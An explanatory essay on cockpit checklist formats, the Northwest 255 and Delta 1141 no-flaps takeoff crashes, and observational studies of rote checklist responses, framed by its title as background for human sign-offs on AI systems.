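# Rote checklist use in aviation cockpits, challenge-response design, and what it offers for human sign-offs on AI systems

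## How a cockpit checklist works

A cockpit checklist is a list of aircraft settings that pilots check at fixed points in a flight to confirm that the aircraft is ready for the next stage. Section 121.315 of the US federal aviation regulations requires each airline to provide a check procedure for use before engine start, takeoff and landing, and in emergencies. The airline must design the procedure so that no crew member has to rely on memory for the items.

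Cockpit checklists became standard after the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on takeoff at Wright Field on October 30, 1935. The crew was very experienced, but an internal lock was still holding the elevator and rudder. The board of inquiry thought it improbable that any pilot would have discovered the locked controls in time, and Air Corps staff responded by writing checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. *Checklist Philosophy*, an essay by the business-jet pilot James Albright, retells the story and notes that similar lists were already in scattered use. The design then changed little for half a century. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA by Degani and Wiener (1990), found that a 1943 bomber checklist was very similar in concept to an airliner checklist from the study's own time.

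Crews run the normal checklist on every routine flight. Abnormal and emergency checklists guide them through a malfunction, such as an engine fire. Degani and Wiener saw much in common between the two kinds and thought the main difference was how often they are used. Pilots rarely use an emergency checklist on a passenger flight, and they know its purpose when they do. They do not always give the normal checklist the same respect. It is also the one that invites rote responses, in which a pilot gives a correct-sounding answer from habit or memory without inspecting the item.

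A normal checklist is a set of short lists, one for each stage, such as before start, taxi, before takeoff and landing. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes one airline that used ten lists with a total of 197 challenge and response items. In 1990 most airlines printed their lists on a card. A printed card can't show which item was done last or keep track of skipped items, but electronic checklists can do both.

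Degani and Wiener break each item into the same three steps, whatever checklist device the crew uses. A pilot hears or reads the item, checks that the control is in the right position or puts it there, and then states the outcome. A colleague can hear the item and the answer, but the check may be silent, so a crew can skip it without the exchange sounding any different.

### The two pilots and the flow

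Two pilots normally operate an airliner. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), an advisory circular from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The roles are separate from rank, since captains and first officers commonly take turns flying. Older texts call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying".

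Many earlier jets also carried a flight engineer, who read out much of the checklist. The engineer didn't fly the aircraft and had fewer outside calls to answer, which left the engineer free to check that the crew did the checklist properly. When manufacturers eliminated the position, the work passed to automation and the two pilots, who already had other duties. Several airline managers told Degani and Wiener that crews in two-pilot cockpits performed checklists less well than they expected.

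Pilots usually set the controls before they pick up the checklist. They do this with a flow, working across a panel from memory in a fixed order, such as left to right or top to bottom. The checklist then repeats only some of the flow's items, either because they are critical or because checking one confirms a whole group. For example, if all the engine indications are normal, the start sequence must have gone correctly, so the pilots can check the indications instead of each step.

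*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a checklist item from the pilot's seat. The pilot runs through the switches, up and down, left to right, and finds them in their usual positions. The air panel comes last, and its six switches and two rotary selectors look good at a quick glance. Then the first officer reads out "Pressurization?" The pilot looks at only the landing altitude selector, one of the panel's eight controls, before replying "Set."

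The captain usually calls for each checklist on the ground, and the pilot flying calls for it in the air. The other pilot then gets out the list and leads it.

### Sequence and voice

Pilots argue a good deal about checklist formats, and much of the argument runs two choices together.

A pilot can use a checklist like a recipe, reading each item and then setting it, which is called read-do. In do-verify, the pilot first completes the flow, a memorized sequence of actions, and then uses the list to confirm the critical items. Dismukes and Berman call this flow-then-check.

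One pilot can run the checklist alone, or two can share it. In the shared form, called challenge-response, one pilot reads out each item (the challenge) and the other checks it and answers aloud (the response). Pilots can use challenge-response for controls they have already set or for controls they are about to set.

Sequence determines whether a crew sets an item and then checks it as a separate step, so the check can catch a mistake in the setting. Degani and Wiener call this protection configuration redundancy. Voice determines whether the crew has mutual redundancy, the protection added when a second person checks the same item.

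### Takeoff flaps in each format

Flaps are panels on the trailing edge of the wing that extend to give more lift at low speed. A jet that tries to take off with its flaps up may be unable to climb. Suppose today's takeoff calls for flap position 5.

Under do-verify with challenge-response, the crew starts with a taxi routine like the one that Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009), in *Hidden Complexities of Cockpit Operations*, present from their observations of routine flights:

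1. The captain calls for flaps 5 and taxi clearance.
2. The first officer moves the flap lever to 5, verifies that the flaps are in position, and obtains the clearance.
3. The captain calls for the checklist, and the first officer reads out "Flaps."
4. Both pilots look at the lever and the indicator.
5. The captain answers "Five," and the first officer goes on to the next item.

Both protections are present. The crew set the flaps at one moment and inspected them at another, and two people did the inspecting.

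A crew can lose both kinds of redundancy while still saying the same words. The captain may hear "Flaps" and answer "Five" from the memory of having asked for it. Degani and Wiener often saw the pilot flying answer immediately in this way, most clearly during busy approaches. They point out that the pilot is then relying on short-term memory instead of checking, so the configuration redundancy is lost. In some cockpits they also saw the reader look only at the card. Nobody then cross-checks the captain, so the mutual redundancy is lost too.

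Airlines differ on what the reader should do after hearing the response. According to the FAA circular, the reader may go straight to the next item or verify the control first, and some procedures have pilots point at the switch or lever. A reader who looks at the indicator only after hearing "Five" makes a primed check, because they already know what it should show. In an independent check, a person looks without first hearing the expected or reported answer. The circular calls for something close to this before engine start, when one pilot programs the navigation computers and the other independently confirms the entries.

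Under read-do between two pilots, the same item goes as follows:

1. With the flaps still up, one pilot reads out "Flaps."
2. The other pilot moves the lever to 5 and checks the indicator.
3. That pilot announces "Flaps, five."
4. The reader looks across to confirm, and reads the next item.

In this format, the crew attends to the flaps only when the checklist item comes up, so there was never any configuration redundancy to lose. If the lever stops in the wrong notch, no later item brings the crew back to it. Mutual redundancy remains as long as the reader actually looks. The format's one distinct advantage is that the reader speaks before the lever moves, which gives the second pilot a chance to object to a wrong action.

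In a single-voice checklist, one pilot both reads the items and answers them. Under do-verify, that pilot sets the flaps during the flow, later reads "Flaps" from the card, checks the setting, and gives the answer. Setting and checking are still separate steps, but the same person does both, so a pilot who wrongly believes the flaps should be at 1 today will set 1 and then confirm it. Degani and Wiener report that several airlines had relaxed their procedures in this way for certain parts of the flight, to cope with the loss of the flight engineer.

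A pilot who runs a read-do list alone has neither protection. For single-pilot aircraft, the FAA circular advises operators to mount the before-takeoff and before-landing lists on the instrument panel. It also advises them to have the pilot touch each control while verifying it, where the aircraft allows this.

Crews do not always use the checklist format that their airline chose. Dismukes and Berman recorded one deviation in which a flow-then-check procedure was "performed as read-do", meaning that the pilots used the card to set items they should already have set during the flow. The crew on that flight therefore lacked the configuration redundancy that the manual provides for.

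### What the FAA's terms mean

Pilots and regulators use confusingly overlapping names for these formats. Degani and Wiener use "challenge-response" for a do-verify list that two pilots run after a flow, though they say "challenge-verification-response" would be more accurate. They call read-do the "do-list," or more exactly "call-do-response."

Order 8900.1, the FAA's handbook for the inspectors who approve airlines' procedures, uses the word "challenge" for the opposite sequence. Albright reproduces the relevant part of its chapter on checklists, which names two methods. In "challenge-do-verify," which is read-do, a crew member makes the challenge before anyone acts, then someone takes the action, then someone verifies it, one item at a time in a fixed order. In "do-verify," the crew completes the actions from memory in whatever order suits, then reads the list and verifies each item. Aviation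 Week's *'Do-Verify' vs. 'Challenge-Do-Verify'* traces the terms to Order 8400.10, an earlier handbook that the FAA has since folded into 8900.1.

| Format | Degani and Wiener's name | FAA handbook's name | Configuration redundancy | Mutual redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-verify, two voices | Challenge-response | Do-verify | Yes, if the answering pilot looks | Yes, if the reader looks too |
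| Do-verify, one voice | No separate name | Do-verify | Yes, if the pilot looks again | No |
| Read-do, two voices | Do-list | Challenge-do-verify | No | Yes, if the reader looks |
| Read-do, one voice | No separate name | Challenge-do-verify in a weaker form | No | No |

The handbook describes challenge-do-verify as "most effective" when one crew member challenges and another acts and responds, but it does not require two people. The bottom two rows of the table therefore have the same name.

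Practicing pilots tend to follow the FAA's usage. BCA's *Checklist Discipline* (2018), a column in an aviation magazine, equates "challenge/response" with challenge-do-verify and contrasts it with "the flow." Degani and Wiener use the same label for the opposite procedure.

The confusion affects what people think the rules require. The handbook says that one crew member should read and a second should confirm and respond on every checklist except those after takeoff and after landing. Albright concludes that crews should run all the other lists by challenge-do-verify. But the sentence is about who speaks, and two pilots can also satisfy it after a flow. On sequence, the handbook says that operators have traditionally preferred do-verify for normal lists, that some have used challenge-do-verify for everything, and that inspectors may approve either method for normal lists. PRISM's *Cockpit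 Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a research brief for aircraft operators, says that FAA regulations "specify" the traditional division, which is stronger than the handbook's wording.

Under the handbook's stricter rule for emergency checklists, inspectors should not accept do-verify unless the operator can provide substantial evidence that it works. Crews seldom use these checklists and know them less well, and many of the procedures are not suited to a memorized flow.

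The handbook lists flaps as a critical item before takeoff, meaning that omitting them directly harms safety. Under its guidance, all flight crew members should confirm each critical item, and at least two should respond aloud.

### Time, workload and interruptions

The handbook considers do-verify faster because a flow lets a crew complete a series of actions "quickly and efficiently." Degani and Wiener agree, since most of the do-lists they knew for transport aircraft were very detailed and slow to run. Albright, however, found do-verify slower on the after-start checklist of a Gulfstream IV business jet. It averaged 3 minutes 14 seconds, with "occasional" mistakes, while challenge-do-verify averaged 2 minutes 55 seconds, with "rare" ones.

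The timing was informal, done in one flight department by a pilot committed to the faster method, and he doesn't give the number of trials. His description of the slower method matters more than the nineteen seconds. The pilot flying raced through the flow, then answered each item as fast as his colleague could read it, usually without looking, while the colleague was too busy reading to look either, so do-verify lost both its redundancies. The comparison shows that a carefully run read-do list beat a rote do-verify list in that department, but not how a carefully run do-verify list would have done.

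Do-verify spreads the workload by letting the two pilots do their flows independently and at the same time. The handbook calls challenge-do-verify "rigid and inflexible" because neither pilot can do another task while it is under way. The same rigidity keeps both pilots involved and makes them agree on each action before it happens.

The two sources differ on the risk of missing an item. Degani and Wiener warn that under read-do, a mistake can easily pass unnoticed after an interruption because there is no second pass. If a radio call arrives between the word "Flaps" and the movement of the lever, and the reader resumes one line too far down, the flaps stay up. Under do-verify, if the same call interrupts the flow, the crew can still catch a forgotten item when they run the checklist, provided the item is on it. The handbook nevertheless says that do-verify carries the higher inherent risk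 of a missed item. Which method is riskier depends on how often a pilot forgets an item in the flow and the crew then misses it on the list, compared with how often a crew skips an item on a read-do list. Neither passage includes a count of these errors.

Other FAA guidance favors do-verify for flaps. Both the handbook and the 2017 circular say that crews should not depend on a checklist to prompt them to change the aircraft's configuration. An operational event should trigger the change, as when a crew lowers the landing gear on reaching the glide path. A crew that follows this advice has already moved the flaps before anyone reads the item, so it is using do-verify for that item, whatever the airline calls its format.

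A crew interrupted during a checklist of any format has to find its place again, and a paper card does not help. *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995), an article from the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, found that some operators had pilots return to the top of the list, others did not, and many pilots had devised their own systems. It quotes an airline pilot on trying to read a checklist during the last 52 miles into Los Angeles, typically amid six frequency changes and a dozen radio transmissions. The FAA circular now advises a crew that is unsure of its place to repeat the appropriate section from the beginning.

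### Why short flights are the hard case

Crews on short routes repeat checklists most often. Degani and Wiener estimate that short-haul crews run through the flight checklists 3 to 10 times a day, and 10 to 30 times in a typical trip of several days. Long-haul crews run them once or twice a day, and perhaps 4 to 8 times in a trip.

Degani and Wiener argue that a long and meticulous checklist may lead some pilots to depart from the procedure and check only the items they regard as critical, which some call the "killer items." One airline's checklist for the DC-9-50, a short- and medium-range jet, had 81 items for engine start, taxi and takeoff alone. At 3 to 10 flights a day, that comes to between 243 and 810 items daily. Pilots at the airline told the two researchers that they were worried about poor checklist discipline in short-haul work.

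Long-haul pilots resisted long checklists less. Their flights cross oceans, where there are few places to land if the crew has overlooked something, and the checklist may be the last chance to find it.

The evidence for this comparison is weaker for long-haul crews. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights, but all at one airline with short- and medium-range aircraft. Their findings on long-haul attitudes come from interviews, and they interviewed only 15 pilots in total, from seven carriers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Long-haul crews run the checklist less often, but they also have more to fear from an omission, so either difference could explain their patience with it.

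Aviation writers often describe the short-haul problem as complacency. They commonly mean a comfortable assumption that all is well, which grows over many uneventful flights and leads a pilot to pay less attention. The Flight Safety Foundation article lists complacency with distraction, fatigue and task overload as reasons a crew may neglect a step, and describes complacency as unlikely in an emergency. The FAA circular associates complacency and boredom with lapses in monitoring when workload is low. Both treat complacency as contributing to the lapse, though the word may just be another name for it.

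## What accident investigations found

Two American airliners crashed, in August 1987 and August 1988, after their crews tried to take off with the flaps up. The first crew never ran the checklist that included the flaps. The second crew ran theirs, and a pilot answered with the correct setting while the flaps were still up. On both aircraft, the horn that should have sounded when the pilots applied takeoff power did not sound.

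The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a report on each crash. Its investigators could compare the pilots' recorded words, timed to the second, with physical evidence of the flaps' position.

### Northwest 255: the checklist nobody started

Northwest Airlines flight 255 left its gate at Detroit on the evening of August 16, 1987, bound for Phoenix with 149 passengers and six crew. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, lifted off near the end of the runway, rolled from side to side and hit a light pole 14 seconds later. The crash killed two people on the ground and everyone on board except a four-year-old child.

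The NTSB's *Crash on takeoff, Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1987) reports that the flaps were up, as were the slats, similar panels on the front edge of the wing. With both set for takeoff, the aircraft would have passed 600 feet above the point where it struck the pole.

Northwest used do-verify at this stage of the flight. Once the aircraft was clear of the ramp, the first officer could extend the flaps without telling the captain. Flaps were then the first item on the taxi checklist. The first officer had to check the flap handle, the indicator and the slat light, set the flaps if he had not already, and call out the setting. The captain had to look at the indicator and call out what he saw. On this flight, both pilots should have said "Flaps 11."

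Neither man made the call. On the ground, the captain had to ask for each checklist by name, and the first officer had to prompt him if he was late. Neither of them mentioned the taxi checklist in the nine and a half minutes between the taxi clearance and takeoff power:

- **20:34:50.** The ground controller clears the flight to taxi and asks whether the crew has the latest recorded airport information.
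- **20:35:43.** The controller extends the clearance and gives a new radio frequency. The first officer repeats the route but does not change the frequency, and then turns to the recorded information.
- **20:36:37.** One of the pilots remarks that the takeoff speeds are okay. Three seconds later the captain says "Trim setting." Both are items on the taxi checklist, but nobody replies to either remark.
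- **20:37:08.** The captain asks whether they can use the assigned runway, the shortest of the three available. The first officer looks up the weight limit. The captain also misses a turn, and the controller has to give them a new route.
- **20:42:11.** The tower clears the flight onto the runway to wait.
- **20:44:21.** Engine power begins to rise for takeoff.

The NTSB noticed that the taxi checklist had no definite cue. Crews could start the before-start list when the cabin door closed, the after-start list when the last engine was running, and the before-takeoff list when they reached the runway. But they could reasonably run the taxi list at any time after the aircraft began to move. Northwest pilots usually finished it within a minute or two. By the time this crew had dealt with the runway question and the missed turn, they had reached a part of the airport where they would normally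 have finished the list. The investigators concluded that the two pilots thought they had completed it.

Investigators could not establish why the first officer had left the flaps up. He may have waited on purpose, expecting the new runway to require a different setting. He may also have been listening to the recorded information when he would normally have moved the lever. Northwest's first officers had such a strong habit of setting the flaps early in the taxi that he may never have forgotten before, so he had little reason to suspect he had this time.

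Northwest's procedure made setting the flaps and checking them separate steps, so the check should have caught a failure to set them. But both were due within the same few minutes, so one series of interruptions could make the crew miss both.

Northwest's crews used to have a later chance to catch the mistake. Until May 1985, they taxied with the flaps at 15 degrees, partly to protect the engines from debris, and moved them to the takeoff position just before entering the runway, so flaps were on the before-takeoff checklist. The airline then changed the procedure so that crews set the takeoff position at the start of the taxi. It added flaps to the taxi checklist and kept them on both lists for a transition period. In December 1986, with FAA approval, it removed them from the before-takeoff list.

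Eight months later, the crew of flight 255 went through the before-takeoff list, which had four items and did not include flaps. They did three of the items properly. The NTSB did not name this change as a cause of the accident. A flaps item at the runway would have given the crew another prompt, but nobody can know whether they would have checked the flaps before answering it.

The crew had been just as informal with the earlier lists. Near the end of the before-start checklist, the first officer read three items together, "Ignition, seat belt sign, beacon." The captain was supposed to deal with each one and answer. Six seconds later the first officer answered for him by saying "They're all on," then declared the checklist complete. The captain said "On, on, on" three seconds after that.

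Pilots who had flown with the captain, however, told investigators that he always used the checklist, and one described his reputation as that of a "strict, by-the-book pilot." The NTSB reasoned that because neither man seemed uncomfortable, both were probably used to working as they did that evening, and that other crews had probably accepted it too. It did not conclude that a significant number of Northwest crews did the same. The recording is better evidence than reputation of how the captain worked that evening, but it covers only that evening.

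### Why the Detroit horn was silent

The DC-9-82 had a takeoff warning system that should have sounded an alarm when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps up. Investigators found that the system had no electrical power, and they traced the interruption to one circuit breaker. They could not determine whether someone had opened the breaker to silence a nuisance alarm, whether it had tripped unnoticed, or whether it had looked closed but failed to pass current. Three of the 19 similar breakers they tested from Northwest's fleet had that last fault. The warning system had a failure light, but it lit only for faults inside the unit and would stay dark if the unit lost power.

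The crew had run a checklist item for circuit breakers before starting the engines. Both pilots were supposed to inspect the panels and answer. The breaker in question was directly behind the captain's seat, where the first officer could see it best. The first officer began, "Circuit breakers, are ah," and two seconds later the captain answered "Checked." One second later, the first officer was on the next item.

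The NTSB concluded that the inspection could not have been thorough. This exchange is the closest thing to a rote response in the Detroit recording, and it concerned the system meant to catch forgotten flaps. A careful inspection might still have found nothing, since the breaker could have opened later or looked normal.

Some Northwest pilots had also begun using the horn to check that the aircraft was correctly set for takeoff. While taxiing, they briefly advanced a throttle and took silence to mean that the settings were correct. They had good reason to check, because a very slight error in the trim setting could trigger the alarm on the runway and force the crew to abandon the takeoff. But the horn is also silent when it has no power, so pilots using this test could not tell a correctly set aircraft from a failed warning system. Investigators found no sign that the crew of flight 255 had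 relied on the horn in this way.

### Delta 1141: "Fifteen, fifteen, green light"

Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth on August 31, 1988, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The cockpit had a crew of three, and the second officer, or flight engineer, read the checklists aloud.

Delta's first officers, like Northwest's, set the flaps after leaving the ramp and did not have to announce it. At Delta, the first officer also answered most of the checklist items on the ground, including flaps, so a pilot who forgot to set them would also be the one confirming them. The captain and the second officer, who served as flight engineer, could look as well, but Delta's manual did not clearly assign either of them to do so, and a second check was therefore not assured.

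The NTSB's *Delta Air Lines, Inc. Boeing 727-232, N473DA, Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, Texas* (1989) describes what disrupted the first officer's routine during a 25-minute taxi. When he would normally have lowered the flaps, a controller told the flight to give way to another aircraft, and he and the captain began discussing where that aircraft was. When they moved again, the second officer started the taxi checklist and the first officer began answering it. The first officer then had a long conversation with a flight attendant visiting the cockpit.

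The crew had shut down one of the three engines to save fuel, and under Delta's procedures they delayed the rest of the checklist until they restarted that engine. They began the restart when they thought they were fourth in line for takeoff. Within 15 seconds, the tower cleared them to pass the aircraft ahead and enter the runway. They had been running their checklists at an orderly pace, but they sound hurried on the recording after the clearance.

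The second officer read out "Flaps," and less than a second later the first officer answered "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." That was the right answer for this takeoff, but the flaps and slats (the panels on the front of the wing) were up, so all three parts of it were false. The two numbers refer to the inboard and outboard flap indicators, and the green light comes on when the slats are out.

The recording can't show where the first officer was looking. The NTSB considered whether he had glanced at the instruments and misread them. On the 727's flap indicators, zero is at the nine o'clock position and 15 degrees is at three o'clock. The needles are horizontal at both settings, so a pilot glancing at them might see that they were level and matched but miss that they pointed the wrong way. Investigators found it much harder to explain how anyone could look at an unlit lamp and answer "green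 light," and they concluded that he had answered without looking.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it is an inference. All three crew members survived and testified that they would have checked the indicators out of habit, but none specifically remembered doing so on this flight. The first and second officers also described other occasions when a pilot had answered the flaps item with the expected setting instead of the actual one. On one occasion, a first officer answered 25 degrees when the flaps were at 15.

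The investigators thought the other two crew members probably did not check the answer. The captain was steering onto the runway, and the second officer was rushing to finish the list.

### Establishing where the flaps really were

At Detroit, the flight data recorder had captured the position of the flaps and slats. Delta's older recorder had not, and some parties to the Delta investigation proposed an explanation more favorable to the crew, that the first officer might have set the flaps to 15 and only the outboard pair had extended. That would have explained why the horn had not sounded and made his answer at least partly true.

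The NTSB compared the flight with the calculated performance of a 727. With only the outboard flaps extended, the aircraft would have left the ground at about 150 knots and climbed away. Instead, it left the ground at 158 knots, then rolled violently while its engines surged, which matched the calculations for a 727 with all its flaps and slats retracted. Nobody could have raised the flaps after takeoff, because retracting them takes about 20 seconds and the flight lasted about 22. The wreckage also showed that the flaps were up on impact.

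In both accidents, eyewitnesses wrongly reported that the flaps were extended. A Delta passenger with some flying experience thought he had seen them extended. At Detroit, two Northwest first officers in other aircraft said the same of flight 255. One was in the aircraft directly behind it and described the flaps as extended, "which is normal." The other was parked about 150 feet from the runway. Both first officers were trained observers with a view of the wing, yet they reported the setting that a pilot would expect to see. Whether they misperceived it at the time or filled in the memory afterwards, their accounts show that expectation can mislead a pilot who is under no pressure to finish a checklist.

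### The second silent horn

On Delta's 727, a switch connected to a thrust lever was supposed to arm the takeoff warning as the pilots applied power. When investigators worked the recovered switch by hand at the crash site, it passed no current on the first two attempts but did pass current on the third. They later found that its contacts were contaminated and its parts did not meet reliably. Boeing considered it unlikely that the parts had slipped before the accident, but accepted that the contamination could have affected the switch.

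Three weeks before the crash, an inspection found the horn "weak and intermittent." Mechanics replaced the horn unit and tested the system. The old unit worked properly after they cleaned its contacts. If the fault was in the switch, the repair would not have fixed it.

The FAA then surveyed 1,190 Boeing 727s and found 35 anomalies in their takeoff warning systems, or about one for every 34 aircraft. Some were only adjustment problems, so fewer than 35 horns would have failed to sound. Twelve of the anomalies involved the throttle switch. In 1979, Boeing had offered airlines a trigger based on engine pressure instead, but Delta had decided it did not need the change.

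During takeoff, each crew also saw a small sign that the flaps or the checklist had been missed. At Detroit, the automatic throttles would not engage at first because the crew had not selected the takeoff mode that the taxi checklist called for. They fixed the problem and continued the takeoff. At Dallas-Fort Worth, a light for the air-conditioning system stayed dark when the engines reached takeoff power. The light could come on only if the inboard flaps were extended. The second officer noticed but did not tell the captain, because the flight did not require the system. Both signs could easily pass for minor equipment trouble, and pilots have little time to diagnose a problem while accelerating down a runway.

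### Recommendations in 1969 and 1988

In 1969, long before the Detroit crash, the NTSB recommended a review of all airline checklists after a Pan American Boeing 707 took off without flaps and crashed. According to Degani and Wiener, each checklist was to remind the crew, immediately before takeoff, that they had completed every item critical to safe flight. Northwest's revised checklist did not do this for flaps. By 1987, the flaps item came up only at the start of the taxi, which on flight 255 was almost ten minutes before takeoff.

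After the Detroit accident, the NTSB examined whether the design of the checklist card had contributed. The taxi and before-takeoff lists were on the same folded section, so a pilot reading the before-takeoff list from the card would have had the unread taxi list in view. Nothing on the card would have shown that the crew had skipped it. Other airlines' cards didn't show skipped lists either, though a few operators already had mechanical or electrical devices that covered or dimmed each completed item.

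Earl Wiener, a professor at the University of Miami, testified that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist, and that he had found nothing in his library on the subject beyond advice about visible type and easy handling. In 1988 the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene a research group to find out whether any method of presenting a checklist led crews to perform better, and it asked for standards on checklist typography. As a result, Degani and Wiener began studying checklists. They started with the printed card but came to regard it as only the "outer shell" of the problem. They thought the core was the design concepts and the social pressures that led some pilots to misuse a checklist or skip it.

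The FAA's first response was slower and more general. It sent its inspectors a bulletin asking them to test takeoff warning systems and make sure airlines' checklists supported the actions crews had to take. Headquarters approved the bulletin in June 1988, but it didn't reach the office responsible for Delta until August 30, the day before flight 1141 crashed. The inspector there mailed it to the airline on September 14. A second bulletin, for smaller operators, called for checklists in "clear, concise, and legible form" without explaining what that meant.

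The NTSB also recommended stricter discipline after the Detroit crash and repeated the advice after the Delta crash. It found that Delta had given captains wide latitude in running their cockpits, and that this captain had let the conversation drift instead of setting the pace. It listed the probable cause of the Delta crash as inadequate cockpit discipline by the captain and first officer and the failure of the warning system. Contributing causes included Delta's slowness to change its procedures and training after rapid growth and a merger.

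This diagnosis is hard to reconcile with another part of the same analysis. The investigators wrote that because checklists are so repetitive, and the right answer is nearly always the same, it is "very easy" for crew members to start reciting them by rote. If repetition does this to competent pilots, those told to be more self-disciplined have to resist the effect while its cause remains. The NTSB offered no evidence that stronger discipline alone would be enough. It also argued that airline management had to take responsibility, since disrespect for checklists develops over time among people who see that nobody minds.

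### What accident reports can establish

Accident reports are most useful for showing how an error happened and in what order. The Delta investigation shows that a two-person exchange can sound perfect when the setting is wrong. The Northwest investigation shows that a good procedure gives no protection if the crew never starts it, and that an interruption can make an unfinished job look finished. These conclusions are possible because investigators could compare the cockpit recordings with the actual flap positions.

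The reports cannot show how common such lapses are. Both flights crashed only because the crew forgot the flaps, the checklist did not catch the omission, and the horn failed. If the horn had worked, the pilots would probably have stopped, set the flaps and taken off a few minutes late, and there would have been no accident to investigate. Accident files therefore include the few lapses that coincided with other failures and omit those that a later safeguard caught. Dismukes and Berman found that most deviations from checklist and monitoring procedures on ordinary flights had no discernible consequence.

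The same two failures recurred on August 20, 2008, when Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, took off from Madrid with its flaps in the wrong position and no warning sounded. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) discusses it alongside the two American crashes. The paper also reviews 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and the associated checklist did not catch the omission.

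Five out of 27 is a substantial share of those accidents, but calculating how often checklists fail would require the number of flights on which a crew forgot something critical, including those on which the checklist caught it. Degani and Wiener had access to thousands of accident and incident records but decided against a statistical analysis. Most of the records described what had happened to the aircraft and did not identify the kind of checklist error behind it.

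Hindsight also affects the choice of details. To support its view that the Northwest crew performed below standard, the NTSB pointed out that they had taxied past their gate on arrival, left the weather radar on after landing and missed a turn on the way out. These lapses were real and may well show a crew having a bad day, but investigators looked for them after 156 people had died and did not compare the crew with others who took off safely that evening. In the same report, the NTSB described the crew's distractions as nothing extraordinary for pilots of their experience.

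It is even harder to say whether a different checklist format would have saved either flight. Northwest already required both pilots to check the flaps aloud while looking at the instruments. Its crew never reached that item on the checklist, so a stricter exchange would not have helped. A device that kept the unfinished checklist on display might have helped if the pilots had looked at it.

Delta could have required the captain to answer too, as Northwest did. This would have involved a pilot other than the one who had forgotten the flaps. But the captain was steering onto the runway at the time and would have heard "fifteen" before he spoke. He might have checked the indicators or simply repeated the number.

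Both crashes could have been avoided even with the flaps up. The NTSB calculated that if the Delta crew had applied full power within three seconds of the stall warning, the aircraft would have gained more than 200 feet before reaching the antenna it hit. The Northwest aircraft would have cleared the light pole by about 80 feet if the captain had held the nose slightly lower. Using a particular checklist is therefore only one of several changes that might have prevented either accident.

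The NTSB also heard evidence from beyond the two flights. A NASA psychologist testified that in realistic simulator trips, crews who ran their challenge-response checklists by the book tended to make fewer errors. This pattern could not show that the checklist method was responsible, because the project was unfinished and careful crews may both follow checklists closely and make fewer errors. He thought there were probably many correct ways to run a checklist, and that what mattered was that everyone agreed on one and followed it every time.

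## What observers and flight recorders show on ordinary flights

To find out how often pilots run a checklist by rote, researchers have to study flights on which nothing went wrong. Some have ridden in the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and noted what the crew did. Others have searched flight recorder data for a check that leaves a physical trace. Both kinds of study found many departures from procedure. Neither can count rote responses exactly, because an observer cannot be sure where a pilot is looking and a flight recorder does not capture it.

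### Habits seen from the jumpseat

Degani and Wiener spent about 140 hours watching crews in Boeing 737s and 757s. With the airline flight managers' agreement, they did not tell the crews what they were studying, because pilots who knew might have been more careful with their checklists. They also watched crews in Airbus simulators, and the pilots' union arranged interviews with ten captains and five first officers.

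Some pilots still picked up the checklist card after they had stopped reading it. On several night flights, a pilot took the card out of its slot but did not turn on a light to read it. Other pilots touched the card, left it where it was, and recited the list from memory. One flight engineer on a Boeing 727 worked from memory for a whole trip while his card sat in a crack at the edge of his panel.

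In some crews, one pilot read out several challenges at once and the other gave a string of answers, much as the Northwest crew did with the ignition, seat belt sign and beacon. Both pilots then had to remember which items had been grouped, although a checklist is supposed to spare them from relying on memory. When a list was long, pilots also tended to set switches such as the lights and transponder as they read them out, which saved time but removed the separate check.

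The pilots described earlier, who answered immediately or never looked up from the card while reading, were on these same flights. Several of those who answered without looking closely had their own safeguard, which was to look over the panel after the whole exchange and see whether their answers had been true. Other pilots said in interviews that they ran a private list from memory just before takeoff. Degani and Wiener considered these habits hazardous because they need spare time at the end of the checklist and a distraction can easily make pilots skip them.

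Many crews skipped or mumbled the call that a checklist was complete. The other pilot then had to infer that the checklist was done from seeing the card put away, which a busy pilot could miss.

Degani and Wiener described these habits but did not measure how common they were. They also gave examples from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports from pilots, controllers and others. In one report, a pilot did not learn that the before-start checklist was unfinished until a mechanic had trouble disconnecting the tow bar with the engines already running. In another, the pilot realized at cruising altitude that the crew had missed the only checklist item about fuel.

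In both cases, a later event exposed the lapse. If a pilot answers "Set" without looking and the switch happens to be set, there is no error to notice or report. Voluntary reports therefore miss most harmless rote responses, and people choose which of the others to report.

### The count from 60 flights

Dismukes and Berman tried to record every visible departure from each airline's procedures. Berman, an airline pilot and the only observer, rode on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008, although one airline supplied only two of the flights. He studied each airline's manual beforehand, took notes during the flight, and wrote them up afterwards so the events could be coded.

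The two researchers called these events "deviations" and mostly avoided the word "error" because some of them were reasonable. A pilot who delays a routine callout to listen to a controller has deviated from the procedure but may have made the right choice.

They counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 314 were in primary procedures, such as navigating, communicating and setting up the aircraft's systems. Another 391 were in monitoring, and 194 were in checklist use, or 3.2 per flight. The checklist deviations fell into six types:

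| Checklist deviation | Times seen | Times someone corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Crew skipped some or all of the flow and set the items from the checklist | 48 | 1 |
| Pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or reported a wrong setting as correct | 43 | 7 |
| Crew omitted an item, or did or answered it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Pilot started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
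| Pilot ran the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Pilot failed to start the checklist | 13 | 10 |

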